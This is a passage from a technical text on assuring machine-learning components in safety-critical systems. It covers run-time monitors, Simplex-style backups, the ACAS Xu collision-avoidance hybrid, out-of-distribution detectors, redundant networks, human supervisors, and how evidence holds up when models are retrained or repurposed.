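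A cage can also check a measurement. In another of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft approaching a target in orbit uses an image-recognition model to estimate the distance. A Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm that combines a prediction of the motion with new measurements, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the model's estimate falls outside this range, the spacecraft can rely on its other sensors or move away from the target.

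The idea is older than its use with neural networks. ECSS traces it to the railway signalling system Elektra, described in 1991, in which a separate rule-based program checked the main control program's commands.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a closely related pattern for control software. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor checks whether the machine is in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, and a switch hands over control before the machine leaves those states.

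Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. The monitor lets the complex controller continue only if

every state the machine could reach before a switch can take effect is in *R*.

For example, suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross. The simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the position every 0.1 seconds and the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the drone can travel another 6 metres before braking starts. The threshold for switching therefore has to be at least 56 metres from the boundary. At 10 metres per second, 15.5 metres would be enough. Both figures assume that the drone does not accelerate before the switch takes effect.

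Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, but they need to know almost nothing about the complex controller. Even if a learned controller steers the drone straight at the boundary, the drone will stop in time, provided that it brakes as expected and the monitor has accurate readings of its position and speed.

This last condition limits Simplex's usefulness for perception. If a learned model supplies a wrong position, both the controller and the monitor use it. Simplex is therefore better suited to models that choose actions than to models that interpret images. For perception, engineers need another source of information, such as the lander's classical estimator or its second sensor.

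The standards body ASTM has turned the pattern into an aircraft standard, F3269. The 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) widened it to aircraft systems in general. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, and its appendices apply the method to ground-collision avoidance, an ML autopilot and a neural network for flight control.

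The standard calls the method run-time assurance. A safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is not working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. ASTM allows developers to use run-time assurance instead of assurance during design or alongside it. As in the space categories, the rigorous assurance applies to the safeguard, whose components must meet the level that the safety assessment requires.

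NASA traces the standard to its own research on small drones from 2015 to 2017. The drones used several monitors at once, including ones for avoiding the ground, staying inside a boundary and making a forced landing. Because these could trigger different actions at the same time, the researchers prioritized protecting people over protecting the aircraft, and safety over the mission. NASA also claims in its slides that the FAA greeted the work as the "golden ring for certifying autonomy", but this is the developers' own account.

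Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers would verify the architecture with formal methods. This is usually easier than verifying the learned component, but it still requires an accurate description of how the aircraft moves.

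### A collision-avoidance network with a table of exceptions

A backup can be smaller than a complete second controller. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, has a hybrid design that keeps conventional data only for situations where its networks might be wrong.

The original system uses tables calculated in advance. Once a second, it takes values such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed, and uses the tables to select one of five advisories: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables need about 4 gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes.

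Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to approximate the tables, and in simulation the networks performed as well as the tables did. However, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that there was no proof that the networks would always prevent a collision.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, responded by changing the architecture. They accepted the standard tables as the specification and built the hybrid in four steps:

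1. Divide the possible inputs into small boxes, with edges at the values listed in the tables.
2. Use formal verification to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in a box.
3. Approve the network for that box if all of these are among the tables' own advisories for the box. Otherwise, keep the relevant part of the table.
4. In flight, check first whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and if not, use the network.

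In 87% of the boxes, the tables give a single advisory, and the network must give the same one for the box to be approved. In the other approved boxes, the network can give any advisory the tables give within the box, so it may switch advisories at a slightly different point than the tables do.

The team made the proof feasible by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and considering only horizontal conflicts with no time left before the loss of vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes. A fast verifier settled many of them in about 15 minutes, and exact verifiers took 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The full problem has about 36.8 billion boxes, and at the same rate, verifying them would take more than 600 years. The team justified the fixed speeds by saying that they represent the worst case most of the time, but a proof for all speeds would need them to represent the worst case every time.

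Published sizes for the networks also vary. Damour and colleagues give 150 megabytes for an earlier set of 45 networks, while *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* gives about 3 megabytes. The smaller figure is more plausible, because a network with six hidden layers of 50 units has about 13,000 parameters, so 45 of them would need about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

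Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a newer version for two simplified, publicly available systems, one horizontal and one vertical. They trained the networks on every point in the tables, tested them on the same points and stored each point that a network got wrong. Testing on the training data, which would normally invalidate the result, is legitimate here because those points are the whole specification.

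| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte. The system has one second to answer, and on a desktop processor each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

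Christensen and colleagues argue that even the worst network could be certified in this way, because the table would correct all its errors. If a network were wrong everywhere, the hybrid would contain the whole original table, so poor accuracy would increase memory use without reducing safety. They also map the design to EASA's objectives, but this mapping is their own interpretation and does not amount to approval by EASA.

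The guarantee holds only at the listed points. Between them, the new version uses the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates between table values. Damour and colleagues had covered whole boxes, but with coarser divisions and a smaller problem. The simplified horizontal system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in each part of theirs. They warn that their sizes do not predict those of a real system.

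The claimed memory savings are also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes of the full system, but their tables are much smaller. Storing a one-byte advisory for each point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Since the hybrid also returns only the advisory at the nearest point, these plain tables would do the same job in less memory. More compact storage could shrink the vertical hybrid to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the 35 MiB plain table.

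Networks that agree with the tables may still allow collisions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated which positions the aircraft could reach when the networks were in control. They verified that the original versions of the two simplified systems were safe under the assumed conditions. This analysis complements the comparison with the tables because it tests the result of following the networks' advice, rather than whether the networks match their specification.

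The hybrid works for ACAS Xu because the system has a complete specification with few inputs. Nobody can list every possible runway image with its correct answer, so the method cannot be used for a runway detector.

### Changing the limits of the system

Other design changes need no second controller or table. The model's miss rate is only one of three factors in the earlier formula for harm. Engineers can also change how often a situation occurs and how likely a miss is to cause harm.

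| Change | How it reduces harm | What engineers must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | Excludes situations in which the model often fails | Someone or something reliably recognises the excluded conditions |
| Lower speed | Leaves more time to detect and stop, and makes collisions milder | The system keeps to the limit, and moving slowly creates no new danger |
| Less authority | Restricts what a wrong output can do | The remaining authority is enough for the task |
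| Extra sensors | Reveal some of the model's errors | The sensors do not all fail in the same conditions |
| Separate hardware | Prevents one fault from disabling both the model and its safeguard | They do not share a critical part, such as a power supply |

Narrowing the conditions of use can greatly reduce a component's failures. If the landing network in the earlier example were not used for landings on snow, it would avoid nearly all its misses without any change to the network. Information about snow would have to come from the pilot or an airport report, because the network's own images are a poor basis for deciding whether there is any.

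Speed affects both the chance and the severity of a collision. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts both its braking distance and its impact energy to a quarter. It also gives the model more images of each obstacle, which is why more misses were acceptable from Pai's sign detector at a lower taxiing speed.

Restricting a model's authority often involves a trade-off. Suppose engineers limit automatic braking to 3 metres per second squared so that a false alarm will not throw passengers from their seats. From 15 metres per second, the vehicle then needs 37.5 metres to stop, compared with about 19 metres at twice the deceleration. The limit makes false alarms less harmful, but the detector must find real obstacles sooner.

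Even a crude sensor can help check a model's output. ECSS gives the example of a model that determines the angle of a spacecraft's solar panels. Temperature sensors already on board indicate which side faces the Sun, so they can reveal a large error in the angle but not a small one.

For category B applications, ECSS suggests running the model and its safety cage on hardware that shares as few resources as possible, including power, memory and data connections. CEN-CENELEC's *Space product assurance* (2021), a companion handbook on software dependability and safety, covers methods for common-cause analysis and for preventing a software failure from spreading.

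The design of the safeguard can also influence the model. Once engineers have set the limits of a cage, they can add a training penalty for outputs that come close to those limits. ECSS expects this to reduce how often the cage intervenes and to improve the model in general. It also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs whenever the cage rejects an output, so that developers can investigate the failures.

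### What the changes cost

Most safeguards reduce performance somewhat. A drone that has to turn back 56 metres before a boundary cannot use those last 56 metres, and a landing system that excludes snow is no help in winter. Extra sensors and computers add weight and use power, and a spacecraft has tight limits on both.

Needless interventions are harder to judge. Suppose a model gives a dangerous output on 1 landing in 10,000, and each dangerous output would cause an accident unless stopped. A monitor catches 99% of these outputs but also intervenes needlessly on 1 landing in 1,000. In a million landings, it prevents 99 accidents and intervenes needlessly about 1,000 times. The monitor improves safety only if fewer than 9.9% of the needless interventions cause an accident.

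If developers improve the model until only 1 landing in a million is dangerous, the same monitor prevents about one accident per million landings and still makes about 1,000 needless interventions. It does more harm than good if more than 0.1% of those interventions cause an accident. A monitor that was worthwhile for a poor model may therefore need to raise fewer false alarms or intervene more gently once the model improves.

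False alarms can also lead people to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did when it responded to them with a one-second delay before braking. According to Christensen and colleagues, TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system now used on airliners, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

The safeguard can fail in ways the original system could not. The lander's gate might reject a correct height and pass on a wrong one, or its input check might overload the computer and delay both estimates. ECSS therefore wants engineers to look for new failure modes after each change.

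ECSS warns that the system may pass through unsafe states while switching control from the model to the backup. For example, the lander might be tilted to avoid a boulder when the gate rejects the model's height estimate. If the backup immediately commands full thrust, the engine will push the lander sideways. The two height estimates may also differ by more than 35 metres at that moment, so the height sent to the flight software would jump suddenly. If the estimates keep moving in and out of agreement, the gate could switch back and forth.

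Engineers can reduce these risks by limiting how quickly the commands change and by waiting several seconds before returning control to the model. They also have to test the backup from the states in which it might take over. A backup that lands perfectly when it has had control from the start may still fail if it takes control at 200 metres above the ground.

If the conventional backup is good enough to protect the system, engineers can often use it all the time and leave out the model. But the model is still useful when the backup is safe but performs worse. For example, a simple controller might always be able to stop a drone but be unable to deliver a parcel. The model can then deliver the parcel, while the backup only has to end the flight safely.

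The approach is least helpful when nobody knows how to build an adequate backup by conventional means. A car in fast traffic may have no safe way to stop immediately, and a camera may be the only sensor that can read a sign. Engineers then have to rely more on narrowing the operating conditions, lowering the speed or giving the model less authority, or else not use the model for that function. ECSS expects better verification methods to eventually let models perform safety-critical functions without a cage, but such methods do not yet work for large networks.

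## How much credit monitors, backups and human operators deserve

A safeguard justifies a lower assurance level for a model only if it works when the model fails. A backup that handles almost every input correctly still doesn't meet this condition if the model also fails on the few inputs the backup gets wrong.

### The miss rate that matters

If harm occurs only when both the model and its safeguard fail, then

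risk = P(model fails) × P(safeguard misses, given that the model failed).

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands, and the system may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million. The safeguard can then miss at most one in 10,000 of the model's failures. Suppose it achieves this in clear air, but fog causes 1% of the model's failures and also blinds the safeguard. Fog alone then causes a dangerous failure once in 100,000 demands (0.001 × 0.01), a hundred times the allowed rate. Improving the safeguard's performance in clear air cannot bring the risk below one in 100,000.

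This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two supposedly separate safeguards at once. In software, according to the literature review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), an outside event such as unexpected input data triggers design defects in two or more modules together. None of the papers the review covered offered a way to identify such failures in neural-network control software or to defend against them.

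Testing the model and the safeguard separately can hide the problem. Suppose fog occurs on 1 demand in 10,000 and the model fails on a tenth of the foggy ones. The safeguard misses every danger in fog and none elsewhere. A test over all demands would put its miss rate at 1 in 10,000, exactly the target, and multiplying that by the model's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a risk of 1 in 10 million. The true risk is 1 in 100,000, because the safeguard misses 1 in 100 of the demands on which the model fails. A team therefore has to measure the safeguard on those demands.

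Aviation's severity classes give a rough idea of how good a safeguard should be to justify lowering the assurance level by one. Each step down in severity permits failures 100 times as often, so the safeguard would have to catch at least 99% of the model's failures to compensate. This is a useful check, but no standard makes it a rule, because assurance levels govern the rigour of development and not the failure rate. To demonstrate 99% under the zero-failure rule, the safeguard must be tested on about 300 of the model's failures and catch all of them.

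### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The lunar lander's input check is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that differ too much from the training data. The system can then ignore the model's output, switch to a backup or alert a person.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review the available methods and find that researchers have done little to verify them in safety-critical fields. They criticise authors who treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe", and point out that even a detector that is right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety. They want developers to specify both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

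Recent measurements still show a large gap between these two goals. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on image classifiers that recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, with false alarms on the other 5%, and counted how many images of other objects it wrongly accepted. The table gives the best detector's result on each set of images, using the most accurate of their classifiers.

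| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants, the easiest of 11 standard sets | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| The hardest of the 11 standard sets | 48.2% |
| The team's new set | 65.0% |

The new set is deliberately hard. It contains 655 images that human labellers had originally placed in one of the 1,000 classes by mistake, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. The standard sets, by contrast, include some images that do show a familiar object, so a detector that rightly accepts them is marked wrong. On the other hand, the team chose the best of the 21 detectors for each set after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one before knowing what inputs it will face.

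Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried models that compare an image with written labels. Given lists of plausible unfamiliar objects, the best of these models still accepted about 51% of the new set. The figure fell to 6% when the team supplied the unfamiliar objects' correct names. Such a detector is therefore much worse at recognising objects that nobody has anticipated, which are the ones engineers most need it to recognise.

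Unfamiliar objects are hardest to detect when they resemble familiar ones. *ICONIC-444* (2026) is a collection of 3.1 million images for testing detectors. On a task involving almonds, the method with the best average result accepted 93.4% of the images of rye flakes and 79.4% of those of blanched peanuts as familiar. Detection got even worse when the researchers allowed fewer false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for many uses, since at ten images a second it means one false alarm every two seconds. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector performs as well as the best detector did on NINCO. It would catch 83 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 61 would be genuine. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, though fewer than if successive images were independent.

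#### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The risk formula depends on the share of the model's failures that the detector catches, and many failures occur on inputs that look ordinary. Hodge and colleagues describe a model that detects traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the model was designed for. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. A third sign may be well represented in the data, but the model may still not have learned to recognise it. An out-of-distribution detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign but is unlikely to flag the third. A model may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case an alarm reduces performance without preventing any harm.

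Suppose a model fails on 100 images, of which 40 are unfamiliar and 60 look ordinary. The detector catches 83% of the unfamiliar ones, or about 33. If the other 60 look no stranger than images the model gets right, the detector flags them at its false-alarm rate of 5%, which catches 3 more. The detector therefore catches about 36 of the 100 failures and cuts the risk by about a third, far short of the hundredfold reduction that would match one assurance level.

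Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, respond to this by separating three kinds of monitor. They set up all three, one after another, around a network that finds runways in simulated landing images:

- **Operating conditions.** This monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply, to check that it is on a permitted approach.
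- **Input data.** This one measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training.
- **Model behaviour.** This one compares the network's internal values with those recorded when it detected runways correctly.

The monitors detect different kinds of problem. The check on operating conditions could not detect the artificial fog the team added to the images, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, but the monitor of image properties might detect it. If the network makes an error on an ordinary image taken from a permitted position, only the monitor of the network's behaviour could catch it.

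Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by its safety gain, which comes from the dangerous outputs it stops; its residual hazard, from the dangerous outputs it lets through; and its availability cost, from the good outputs it rejects. The conditional miss rate in the risk formula is the share of all the model's failures that the monitor lets through. A score for how well a monitor tells familiar images from unfamiliar ones does not provide this rate.

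Some newer monitors are designed to detect the dangerous error itself. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when an object detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a large general-purpose vision model, which can reveal a failure even when the detector's internal values look normal. This approach uses the available information better than an alarm for anything unusual, but it makes one learned model the safeguard for another, and both work from the same image.

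### Two networks instead of one

ECSS advises against this because one cause may defeat both models. The researchers who built the level D airport-sign reader took the opposite course in a later design. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and argued that the whole system could reach level C while each network stayed at level D. They made the two networks as different as they could:

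| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Detection method | Finds and classifies signs in one stage | Proposes likely places, then classifies them |
| Main image-processing network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, which are also required to run on different electronic hardware. A comparator passes on the first network's result if both networks report the same class of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

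The networks still share one forward-facing camera, so glare or a dirty lens affects both. Both sets of images also follow the same written requirements for airports, weather, times of day and distances. If those requirements omit something important, neither network learns it. If both networks miss a sign, their outputs agree, so the comparator doesn't detect the error.

The comparator also accepts loose matches. It measures agreement as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and accepts anything above 0.32. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, score 0.33 and pass. In their earlier study, Dmitriev and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped the true position by more than 50%. They chose the new threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, but availability does not measure how many dangerous errors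 the comparator would let through.

A large part of the argument for level C depends on the comparison between the two networks. The team examined 23 objectives that the higher level adds. It met 14 directly, covered four by testing the models, and relied on the two-network architecture for the other five, including those on tracing and coverage. That would be reasonable if the networks rarely failed together, but the team does not report how often both missed the same sign.

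Its small earlier test set could not have settled the matter either. That set would have provided only one or two missed signs for testing the second network, and demonstrating 99% would take about 300.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes an older aviation pattern that allows a complex function to be at level C because a simple monitor at level A oversees it. In the sign reader, by contrast, no part that recognises signs has more than level D assurance, and EASA's current guidance rules out lowering a function's level in this way in any case.

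#### What shared errors do to the calculation

Two networks, like the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed, give the full calculated benefit only if they fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) starts with independent failures, which would make testing much easier, and then examines what happens when the errors are linked.

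For two networks with the same failure probability *p* and a correlation ρ between their failures, the standard result is

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = *p* + ρ(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.001 and no correlation, the second network misses 1 in 1,000 of the first one's failures, so both fail together once in a million images. With a correlation of 0.1, weak by the standards of most fields, it misses about 1 in 10. The pair then fails together about once in 10,000 images, a hundred times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Improving the individual networks would also help less than expected, because the conditional miss rate approaches the correlation, ρ, as *p* approaches zero.

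The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* results set a lower limit on shared errors, although for detectors of unfamiliar images and not for sign readers. On the hard set, the two best combinations of ordinary classifier and detector wrongly accepted 64.4% and 65.0% of the images. These shares add up to 129.4%, so at least 29.4% of the images must have been accepted by both. The combination with the 65.0% rate therefore missed at least 46% of the images that the other one missed, even though the two classifiers differed in design, size and training data. The images were unusually hard, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use, but it shows how little a second network may add on the cases where the first needs help.

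Networks that differ less offer even weaker protection. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), researchers trained five versions of a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, changing only the random starting weights. They used disagreement among the five to predict the system's failures, but the predictions were inaccurate, perhaps partly because similar networks can agree on the same wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues consider such groups of networks inadequate for most safety-critical systems in operation, but acceptable for verification and less critical uses.

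The ECSS advice is a sensible default, because nobody can find the shared weaknesses of two networks by inspecting their weights. Taken literally, however, it is too strict about pairs of networks that use different sensors and too lenient about conventional backups that share a sensor with the network. A radar network and a camera network may share fewer causes of failure than a network and a conventional algorithm that use the same camera and are both affected by fog on its lens.

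### People as safeguards

The same formula applies to an operator, using the rate at which the person misses a danger when the model has failed. This rate can be much higher than the person's miss rate when working alone.

Suppose a radiologist reading scans without help misses 10% of tumours, and a model misses 5%. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 0.5%. That figure is too low if the tumours the model misses are harder to see, or if a scan marked "clear" leads the radiologist to search less carefully (automation bias). If the radiologist misses 30% of the tumours that the model missed, and always accepts the model's correct findings, the combined rate is 1.5%, which is three times the calculated figure but still far below the 10% the radiologist would miss alone. The supervision is still worth having, but multiplying the miss rates overstates its benefit.

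A controlled study can separate automation bias from the misses readers would make unaided. One group reads scans with the model's wrong output, and a comparable group reads the same scans with no output. The difference between their miss rates measures automation bias. The risk calculation should use the miss rate of the group that saw the output, because it includes both effects.

Having operators make their own judgement before they see the model's output can reduce its influence on them. A radiologist who records a finding before seeing the model's result cannot be swayed by it, although both may still miss a faint tumour. This takes longer, since the radiologist has to read every scan in full. A pilot watching live guidance rarely has that option, and a pilot looking into the same fog as the camera has little independent information.

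#### Time to notice and act

A person also needs enough time to notice the failure, understand it and respond. Suppose a car alerts its driver to take over, and response times for attentive and distracted drivers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one second. If attentive drivers take three seconds on average, 84% of them respond within four seconds and 99.9% within six. If distracted drivers take five seconds on average, only 16% of them respond within four seconds and 84% within six.

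The same alert therefore deserves very different credit depending on what the driver was doing. A failure without an alert is harder to handle, because the driver has to notice it first. The Tempe crash showed that an operator can miss a failure altogether, but one crash isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

False alarms also use up the driver's attention. If a detector of unfamiliar inputs alerts the driver and only one alert in 61 is genuine, the driver has good reason to expect the next one to be false. A developer therefore cannot measure the detector and the driver separately and multiply the results. The trial has to test them together, with the detector's usual rate of false alarms.

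Human supervision is most credible when the person has time and information besides the model's output. In an ECSS example, a model calculates a mission plan for a rocket launch, and a person checks it for major errors and can veto it. The reviewer can compare the plan with known limits and postpone the decision. ECSS also mentions human control as an option when no other safeguard is available or when trust in the model is limited. A safeguard is most needed in those cases, but that doesn't show that a person will be an effective one.

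#### How much a trial with people can prove

Trials with people can support only modest claims. The best controllability rating in ISO 26262 after C0 assumes that at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 drivers, all of whom must succeed. At the same confidence, 59 drivers without a failure would show that at least 95% could avoid harm, and 29 would show at least 90%.

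A trial can surprise each driver only once, because after the first failure the driver expects another and watches more closely. Testing one driver with ten failures is therefore no substitute for testing ten drivers with one failure each. A short session is also weak evidence of how someone would respond after using the system without trouble for a year. To support the one-in-10,000 miss rate from the fog example, a developer would need to test about 30,000 drivers, none of whom missed the failure. A safety case that gives an operator this much credit rests on an assumption that no practicable trial could confirm.

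### Credit by cause of failure

If nobody has measured how a safeguard performs when the model fails, there is a case for giving it no credit. A cautious analyst has to assume that it may miss every failure, so the risk is the model's own failure rate. Giving credit can also reduce the evidence needed to justify it. If credit lowers the level required of the model, the team may test the model less and find fewer failures on which to try the safeguard.

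But giving no credit would treat a vehicle with a well-tested radar backup like one without any backup. Manufacturers would have less reason to fit backups, and regulators might reject a combination that is safer than either part alone. Civil aviation has long given credit for independent monitors, and the radiologist example shows that even an imperfect check can prevent most of the harm.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if engineers give credit separately for each cause of the model's failures. Let *c*ₖ be the share of failures due to cause *k*, and *m*ₖ the safeguard's miss rate on those failures. Then

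risk = P(model fails) × Σ *c*ₖ × *m*ₖ.

If the team has no evidence for a cause, it sets *m*ₖ to 1. In an invented example, a camera network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and has radar as its backup.

| Cause of the camera network's miss | Share of misses | Radar also misses | Obstacles missed by both, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 60% | 1% | 6 |
| Unusual object | 39% | 5% | 19.5 |
| Snow covering both sensors | 1% | 100% | 10 |
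| All causes | 100% | 3.6% | 35.5 |

Without the radar, the car would miss 1,000 obstacles per million. The radar reduces this 28-fold, less than the hundredfold reduction that would match one level. Excluding snow from the operating conditions removes 10 of the remaining misses. If engineers could also cut the radar's miss rate on unusual objects to 1%, the radar would catch 99% of the camera's misses in the remaining conditions.

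Four kinds of evidence would support the figures in such a table:

- **Different sensing principles.** Radar does not depend on visible light, so there is a physical reason to expect it to work in low sun. A second camera would need test results to show the same.
- **Separate hardware.** A shared computer or power supply is itself a cause of failure with a miss rate of 100%. Engineers have to remove it or count it.
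- **Measured conditional miss rates.** The team has to run the safeguard on cases where the model really failed. Showing the 1% in low sun takes about 300 such misses, and the 5% on unusual objects takes about 60, with the radar catching them all.
- **Time to act.** A backup or a person has to respond before harm becomes unavoidable, including the time needed to recognise that the model is wrong.

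The measurements are the most expensive part, but a team can collect many of them on purpose, for example by driving towards the sun in the early morning, except for causes that nobody has thought of. The team can allow for these by reserving a share of the failures for unknown causes and giving the radar no credit for that share. If the share is 1%, unknown causes add a risk of 10 missed obstacles per million, the same as snow, however well the radar does in tests. The team has to judge how large the share should be, and can check that judgement against the causes of failures that appear in later tests and in service.

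## When the model, the system or the use changes

A qualification applies to one version of a model, in one system, for one use under stated conditions. A carmaker may later retrain the model, replace the camera or use the system for a new purpose, and traffic can change independently of the carmaker's decisions. Engineers then have to work out which evidence still holds, because repeating the whole qualification after every change is rarely practical.

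The earlier formula for harm combines how often each situation occurs, how often the model misses something in it, and how likely a miss is to cause harm. The table applies it to a car whose camera-based detector warns the driver about people and objects ahead, with radar as a backup.

| Change | What it affects | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Miss rates | Hazard analysis, requirements, tests of the display and brakes | Tests of the model and of the version on the car's computer, settings of its monitors, share of its misses that the radar catches |
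| New camera, processor or downstream software | Miss rates, or the harm a miss causes | Training records, tests of parts that the change cannot affect | Comparison of old and new outputs, tests of the connected parts |
| Shifted operating conditions | How often each situation occurs | Miss rates in situations already tested | Mix of situations, tests in any new ones |
| Automatic braking instead of a warning | Harm caused by misses and false alarms, and the limit on it | Measured error rates | Hazard analysis, assurance level, targets, amount of testing, credit for the driver |

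### What each change does to the evidence

Retraining can make a system worse even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose the old detector missed 300 people in 30,000 test encounters and the radar also missed three of those 300, so both sensors missed the same person once in 10,000 encounters. The retrained detector misses only 240 people, including 150 whom the old version also missed and 90 whom it found. If the radar still misses 1% of the 150 but misses 10% of the 90, both sensors now miss the same person about 3.5 times in 10,000 encounters. The car is 3.5 times as likely to miss someone altogether, even though the detector makes a fifth fewer errors. The team therefore has to measure the radar again on the new model's failures.

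When the camera changes, engineers can mount the old and new cameras on the same car, record the same scenes and compare the detector's outputs. Any situation where the outputs differ needs new tests. New downstream software doesn't change the model's measured miss rate, but it may require a lower one. For example, if the software in Pai's system required seven detections of a sign instead of six, a network with a 10% miss rate would no longer be good enough.

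If the car starts driving more at night, its night miss rate still applies and the team only has to recalculate its average miss rate. If delivery robots appear on the roads, the team has no miss rate for them and must run new tests. The right answer for the same image can also change, which engineers call concept drift. For example, a city might replace flexible plastic posts with steel ones that look identical. A test set that labels such posts as harmless would then count the wrong behaviour as correct.

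Moving from warning to braking changes the system's purpose, and in the earlier comparison it raised the level from ASIL B to ASIL D. The old tests are still valid measurements, but there may be too few of them. If a detector gives no false alarms in 1,000 hours of testing, that supports a rate below 3 per 1,000 hours, which might be acceptable for a warning. But if 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the same evidence is consistent with up to 30 unnecessary brakings a day. The higher level may also require independent reviews that nobody did during development. Reviewers can do some of this work later if the team kept its data and records.

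### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device makers in the United States can agree on some changes with the FDA before they make them. Congress added this option to the law in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that contain AI. A manufacturer submits a plan for the changes with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes later without a new submission. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main review routes for devices.

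The plan first describes each change and the performance the changed device must reach. A modification protocol then explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and deliver the update. Finally, an impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the manufacturer must consider the changes individually and together.

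The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices, and its examples cover all four kinds of change:

| Change | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining reduces an intensive-care monitor's false alarms and keeps its sensitivity within an agreed margin | The retrained monitor can also predict a crisis before it begins, and the maker wants to claim this |
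| Surroundings | Skin-lesion software runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed minimum | The software uses images from a thermal camera |
| Conditions | Retraining improves ventilator settings for a subgroup of the intended patients | Cancer-imaging software uses data from patients outside the intended population |
| Use | None, because changes must stay within the intended use | The skin-lesion software goes directly to patients instead of doctors |

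Even a listed change needs a new submission if the manufacturer can't follow the protocol. In another example, the plan for the ventilator software covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in the plan, so the agreed test no longer applies.

In the intensive-care example, each retrained model is compared with the original device rather than with the previous version. If each version could be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 95% to 85% without any of them failing a test.

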